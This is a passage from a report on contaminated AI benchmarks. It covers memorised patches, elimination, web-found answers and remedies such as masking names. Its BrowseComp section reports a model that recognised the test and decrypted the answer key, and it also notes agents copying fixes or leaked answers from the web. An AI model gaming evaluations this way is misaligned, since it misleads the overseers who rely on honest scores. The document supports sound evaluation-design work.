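Masking gene names helps explain why the agents ignored the evidence. When Zhang and Li replaced the names with codes in ten questions, the share of runs in which the Claude agents followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The share in which they kept the original answer fell from 36% to 4%, and their evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%. Both versions contained the same reversals, so the agents were clearly able to do the analysis, but their knowledge of the genes had stopped them from accepting the result.

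Evidence-grounded accuracy did not rise further, mainly because agents can still answer by elimination when codes replace names. One agent explained that G21386 wasn't in the dataset, so it chose that option by ruling out the others.

One result fits this explanation less well. If prior knowledge competes with the data, agents should follow reversed evidence less often on questions they can answer from memory. Instead, they followed it more often, in 62% of the runs where they had answered correctly without data and 57% of the others. But this comparison is between different questions, which may vary in other ways, while the masking experiment changes only the names in the same questions.

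Masking the gene names barely changed the agents' accuracy on the original evidence. But when the evidence was reversed and the names were left visible, the agents still gave the same answer in over a third of runs, even though the data now contradicted it. A designer who saw only the scores on the original evidence might have wrongly concluded that the names hardly mattered.

### Why a single run can't settle the matter

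Zhang and Li prove that the log of a run can't establish whether an agent's answer depended on the evidence. They imagine two agents working on the original tendon file. Both compare the activity of the four genes, write down that PECAM1 stands out most in endothelial cells and answer PECAM1. One would have named whichever gene stood out most, while the other would have answered PECAM1 whatever the calculation showed. Their logs are identical, so anyone who sees only the logs must give them the same score. Their answers would differ only on a file where the data support another gene.

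A log can still prove that an agent did not use the data, for instance by showing that the agent never opened the file. If the agent saved a program that calculates the answer, someone can also run that program on reversed data, but this amounts to a second run.

Zhang and Li gave a language model judge the benchmark's stored answer and logs of runs on reversed data. In only about 12% of comparisons did the judge score a run that had followed the evidence higher than one that had not. This rose to 83% after they told the judge that matching the stored answer was not enough. They could measure the improvement only because they knew which answer each edited file supported.

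Testing a whole benchmark this way takes a lot of work. Only 22 of BAISBench's 193 questions have an answer that a single statistic can decide, and the original data did not support the stored answer for four of those. Zhang and Li built every edited version by hand, and each one required new runs of every agent. For a coding task, a designer would have to change the behaviour that the issue and the hidden tests require, so that the memorised patch would fail.

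## Routes to the answer that alteration leaves open

Even if no model can recognise the altered material, an agent can still get the right answer without doing the task. It may apply a fix it remembers, rule out the wrong options or find the answer online. If the designer publishes the altered version, later models can memorise that too.

### A remembered fix works under any name

Renaming blocks only knowledge that depends on names. GPT-5.2 needed to recall the exact name `edit_only` because the hidden tests used it. But the fix for Django's login bug is to make the function stop early if the username or password is missing, and an agent can write that check whether the variable is called `username` or `v2`.

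General methods also still work after names are changed. An agent that knows a standard shortest-route algorithm can use it on a map with invented place names, and most designers would want it to. But in coding tasks, there is no sharp line between knowing how a type of bug is usually fixed and remembering how somebody fixed the specific bug in the task.

Evaluators look for signs of memorization in the agent's output. If its code matches the developers' code in details that the task did not specify, such as the wording of comments, the agent probably remembered those details.

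### Measuring overlap with the original code

Each of the 186 tasks in *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) is based on a public GitHub project, but the agent starts with an empty folder and a written specification, so there is no code to rename. The agent has to build the whole program offline and pass hidden tests. Software engineers wrote the specifications and tests from scratch with the help of a language model.

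To look for memorised code, Ding and colleagues split each program into tokens, here meaning names, numbers and symbols. They took every run of 12 consecutive tokens in the agent's code and calculated

containment = runs that also occur in the original project / all runs in the agent's code

This example uses runs of three tokens for simplicity. The line `total = total + item` has five tokens, which form three overlapping runs. If the agent writes `total = total + price`, two of its three runs match, so containment is 67%. If it writes `v3 = v3 + v4`, none match, although the line does the same thing.

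| Model | Highest containment on any task (%) | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.4 | 30 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.8 | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5 | 24 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.9 | 2 | 1 |
| Eight other models | 33.3 | 0 | 0 |

The eight other models built the same programs and never exceeded 33.3%, so shared coding habits are unlikely to explain values above 90%. Some models evidently reproduced long stretches of projects they could not see. The specification has to describe the functions that the tests call, and that description may have been enough of a cue.

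High containment did not reliably lead to success. Opus 5's solve rate was 9.6 percentage points higher on tasks with containment above 50% than on its other tasks. The difference was +5.3 points for Opus 4.8 and −0.6 for Fable 5. With only 25 tasks in the high-containment group, the margin of error for Opus 5 is about 20 points, so we can't rule out that memory helped it considerably.

The measure also divides by the length of the agent's code, not the original's, so an agent that copies one small part of a project and omits the rest can score close to 100% and still fail most of the tests.

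### What overlap misses

*SWE Atlas* uses a simpler comparison, the Jaccard similarity. For each successful patch, it divides the number of added lines that also appear in the gold patch by the number of distinct lines in the two patches combined. On refactoring tasks, where agents reorganise code without changing what it does, the average was 0.51 for Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On test-writing tasks, it was between 0.08 and 0.11.

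*SWE Atlas* interprets the refactoring figures to mean that patches share a third to a half of their lines, which is too low. Two 100-line patches with 67 lines in common have a similarity of 67/133, or about 0.50, so a similarity of 0.51 means that patches of equal length share about two-thirds of their lines. This is still not strong evidence of memory, because refactoring often moves existing lines that the agent can read in the repository. However, an average can hide a few copied patches among many original ones.

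Low overlap is even harder to interpret. If overlap is measured in runs of 12 tokens, changing one name breaks up to 12 runs, so an agent can reproduce a fix in slightly different words and score close to zero. It can also remember the idea and write it another way, for example by replacing a loop with a built-in function.

Renaming makes a remembered fix harder to detect by comparing patches. An agent in a renamed repository will write the fix with the new names, so it will overlap little with the gold patch. Evaluators should translate the agent's patch back into the original names before they measure overlap. SchrodingerRepo makes this easy because it already stores the patch under those names.

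### Memorised patches that agents did not seem to use

Sealing a repository's history doesn't remove what a model has already memorised, so Cuadron and Gupta also tested for memorisation directly, then looked for it in the agents' work. In the direct test, they showed each model the first 40% of a section of a developer's patch and had it write the rest. They counted a continuation as near-verbatim if its similarity to the real text was at least 0.9.

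Fable 5 reproduced 15.1% of the sections near-verbatim, and Opus 5.5 reproduced 19.2%, including 27 sections exactly. Opus 5 reproduced 14.1%, although it refused about a third of the requests. Opus 4.8 reproduced 4.9%, and none of the GPT, GLM and Kimi models exceeded 1.7%.

The models could also continue other old code from the same projects. Fable 5 did so at a rate of 14.5% and Opus 5.5 at 13.8%, and neither rate differed significantly from the same model's rate on the benchmark. The models had probably memorised the projects in general and had no special knowledge of the benchmark.

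This knowledge hardly showed in the agents' solutions. For each of the ten models, the average similarity between its patches and the developers' was only 0.22 to 0.30. On the requests behind the 27 sections that Opus 5.5 could complete exactly, its solutions contained an average of 20% of those sections' lines. Patches that closely resembled the developers' were no more likely to pass. For every model, the success rates of the most similar tenth and the least similar tenth differed by less than 3 percentage points.

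One likely reason is that the memory test used an almost ideal cue, the developers' own opening lines. In a run, the agent instead gets a newly written specification and builds on code it wrote for earlier requests. The developers' patch may not fit that code.

Cuadron and Gupta also compared how often each model completed a chain of 20 requests in projects it had memorised and in the others:

| Model | Memorised projects | Difference in chains completed (points) | 95% interval |
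|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56 | −4.6 | −17.6 to +7.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33 | +8.9 | −4.6 to +21.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 19 | −7.2 | −24.4 to +10.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18 | +10.6 | −7.3 to +28.4 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the intervals are wide, and Cuadron and Gupta warn against treating the result as proof that memory has no effect.

A rough calculation suggests that memory is unlikely to have changed the top of the ranking. Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 came first and second, completing 66.7% and 61.6% of chains, and GPT-6 Astra came third with 53.2%. Even if Opus 5 gained 21.9 points from memory on 33 of the 140 projects, its overall score would rise by about 5 points, less than its 8.4-point lead over Astra. The next four models are within 3 points of Astra, so a small memory effect could change their order. The calculation assumes that memory helped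 only in projects where the test detected it.

### Ruling out the other options

One of the listed answers to a multiple-choice question is correct, so an agent can reach it by eliminating the others. In Zhang and Li's tests, agents could still choose a deleted gene this way when codes replaced the names.

Masking the names reduced the problem. On the ten masked questions, the Claude agents' score without the deciding evidence fell from 79% to 52%. Most of the drop came from Haiku, which fell from 63% to 13%. Opus still scored 73% and Sonnet 70%.

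Elimination was also common when the names were visible. In about one in five correct answers on the 18 BAISBench questions, the agent kept its answer when the evidence was missing but followed the data when the evidence was reversed, which fits elimination. In a similar share, the agent kept its answer in both cases, which fits recall.

The simplest remedy is the extra option that Zhang and Li offered, which says that the data are insufficient. These are the Claude agents' scores on the 18 questions after Zhang and Li removed the evidence, with real gene names:

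| Model | Without the extra option (%) | With it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56 | 9 |
| All three | 77 | 31 |

The option did not measurably reduce accuracy when the evidence was intact: accuracy was 97% with it and 95% in the earlier runs without it. In one of those earlier runs, Sonnet had detected that a gene was missing but still gave the expected answer, calling it "a low-confidence extrapolation". It chose the new option once that was available, so the original format had given it no way to report the problem.

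The new option had much less effect when the data pointed to a different answer. The agents' credit for the original answer fell from 30% to 21%, and they chose the new option in 6% of runs. They were right to choose it rarely, because reversed data do support an answer. Agents also still answered many questions about marker genes by elimination.

Zhang and Li did not test the obvious combination of the extra option and masked names. Designers should also include some questions where "insufficient" is correct. Otherwise an agent loses no points by ignoring the option, and a model trained on similar tests may learn to do so.

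Designers could also delete the gene for one of the wrong options. If the names are masked, elimination then leaves two candidates instead of one. Removing the list of options would prevent elimination entirely, but many genes mark endothelial cells, so the answer key would have to accept all of them.

### Finding the answer on the web

An agent with internet access may find the benchmark itself. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) measured this with three search agents from the company Perplexity. They checked whether the pages each agent retrieved included a copy of the test on Hugging Face.

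On HLE, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, the agents retrieved such a copy for about 3.4% of questions. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA. In some logs, an agent discarded its own calculation and used the answer it had found.

Sonar Deep Research, one of the three agents, was about 20 points more accurate on the affected HLE questions than on the rest. Those questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15 points, which is better evidence that the copies had helped.

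A 15-point gain on 3.4% of the questions adds only about half a point to the overall HLE score. That could matter when two models are almost tied, but it would not explain a large lead. The half-point estimate may understate the total effect, because Hugging Face is only one source. Restricting the search to pages from before each benchmark's release lowered scores on HLE and SimpleQA, so later pages on other sites may have contained answers too, though some may have provided legitimate help.

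How often agents find answers online depends heavily on the agent and the task. Han and colleagues found that search agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved Hugging Face pages in 2025. In *SWE Atlas*, agents looked for files on GitHub in only 4 of 210 trials, and all four failed. But in Cursor's 2026 audit, Opus 4.8 took the fix from the web in more than half of its runs.

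Renaming makes a search harder, since looking up `LedgerSuite` won't lead to Django, but an agent that recognises Django can still search for the original names. Only cutting the network connection fully prevents this, and doing so interferes little with most coding and data tasks if designers install the necessary software beforehand. When a task requires the web, evaluators have to block known copies and check the logs for others.

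### A model that recognised the benchmark

BrowseComp tests whether agents can find obscure facts online, so evaluators can't run it offline. *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, summarises a case from March 2026. Opus 4.6 worked out that it was being tested, identified the test as BrowseComp and obtained correct answers from the encrypted answer key.

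Anthropic corrected the model's scores in its system card, the report that accompanies a model's release. An improved check had flagged 11 unintended solutions in runs where several agents worked together. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and ran those questions again. The agents got 8 of the 11 right, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also flagged 11 solutions for Sonnet 4.6, which got 5 right the second time, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

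These corrections cover every unintended solution that the check found, so they don't show how often a model recognised the benchmark. Marking such answers wrong without rerunning the questions can overcorrect, because the agents found 13 of the 22 answers again without the leaks. Anthropic did this for the single-agent scores, where it marked 3 of Opus's answers and 9 of Sonnet's as incorrect.

Altering the questions might not have prevented the BrowseComp case. Replacing names hides where a question's facts come from, but a model may recognise a benchmark from the style of its questions. Encrypting the answers stops a model from reading them by accident in its training data, but an agent that can run code may still decrypt them, so the key should be somewhere the agent can't access.

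### When the altered version becomes public

A later model can memorise a fixed disguise, which is why SchrodingerRepo and KTD-FIN keep changing their substitute names. Zhang and Li used the same gene codes in every run, so publishing their masked questions with the answers would undo the masking. Designers can avoid this in several ways:

| Control | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
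| New random names and order for each run | Checking every version, and extra runs because scores vary between versions | Memory of the underlying fix or finding |
| Private tasks | Outsiders can't check the tasks or repeat the results | Memory of any public source, and leaks by people with access |
| Post-cutoff tasks | Writing new tasks for each generation of models | Older code and data inside the new tasks |
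| Random strings that decide the answer | Finding tasks where an arbitrary detail can matter | Memory of everything else in the task |

New random names take the least work when a script can produce and check them. The script should also shuffle the answer options. But renaming a repository doesn't change its bug, so a model that has learned the fix can apply it to every version. If the designer publishes the script, developers could also use it to generate training data, and their models might learn to recognize the original tasks despite the changes.

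Keeping a task private protects its solution as well as its names, provided that the task is original. If the task is based on a public repository, the code is still public, and the solution may be too. Hugging Face lets owners limit who can download a dataset, but Han and colleagues point out that anyone with access can upload an unrestricted copy. Privacy also makes faulty tests harder to find. Outsiders could not have audited SWE-bench Verified if its tasks had been secret.

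*DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) makes the answer depend on something no model could have memorised beforehand. The benchmark tests whether coding agents remember earlier work, and each of its 60 tasks has three sessions. An early session might contain a reviewer's rule that all future exports from a module must include a particular random string. The third session's instructions and files don't contain the string, but the hidden test requires it exactly.

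In Singh's later experiment, agents without memory of the earlier sessions passed 21 of 180 attempts, or 12%. Agents with a word-for-word record of the earlier events passed 82, or 46%. Agents could not have guessed a long random string 21 times, so some tasks can presumably be solved without one. In an earlier round, agents without memory did too well on two of the ten task types for the comparison to be informative. Designers who use random strings should run the same no-memory baseline to check that the answer depends on them.

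Singh kept the hidden tests and solutions out of the agents' files but does not claim to have isolated the agents from the network. The strings also have to be new for each evaluation, because a published string is no harder to memorise than a gene name.

For an ordinary coding task, a designer could require the fix to include a random error code. This would prove that the agent had read the instructions, but the agent could still recall the rest of the patch. The idea works better for data tasks, where the random element can be the result itself. GeneBench-Pro already uses synthetic genetic data with a known correct answer. If a program generated new data with a different effect for every run, the agent would have to calculate the answer, which would not have existed before the run. Such data are less realistic than data from a real tendon study, and the designer has to make sure they don't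 follow an obvious pattern.
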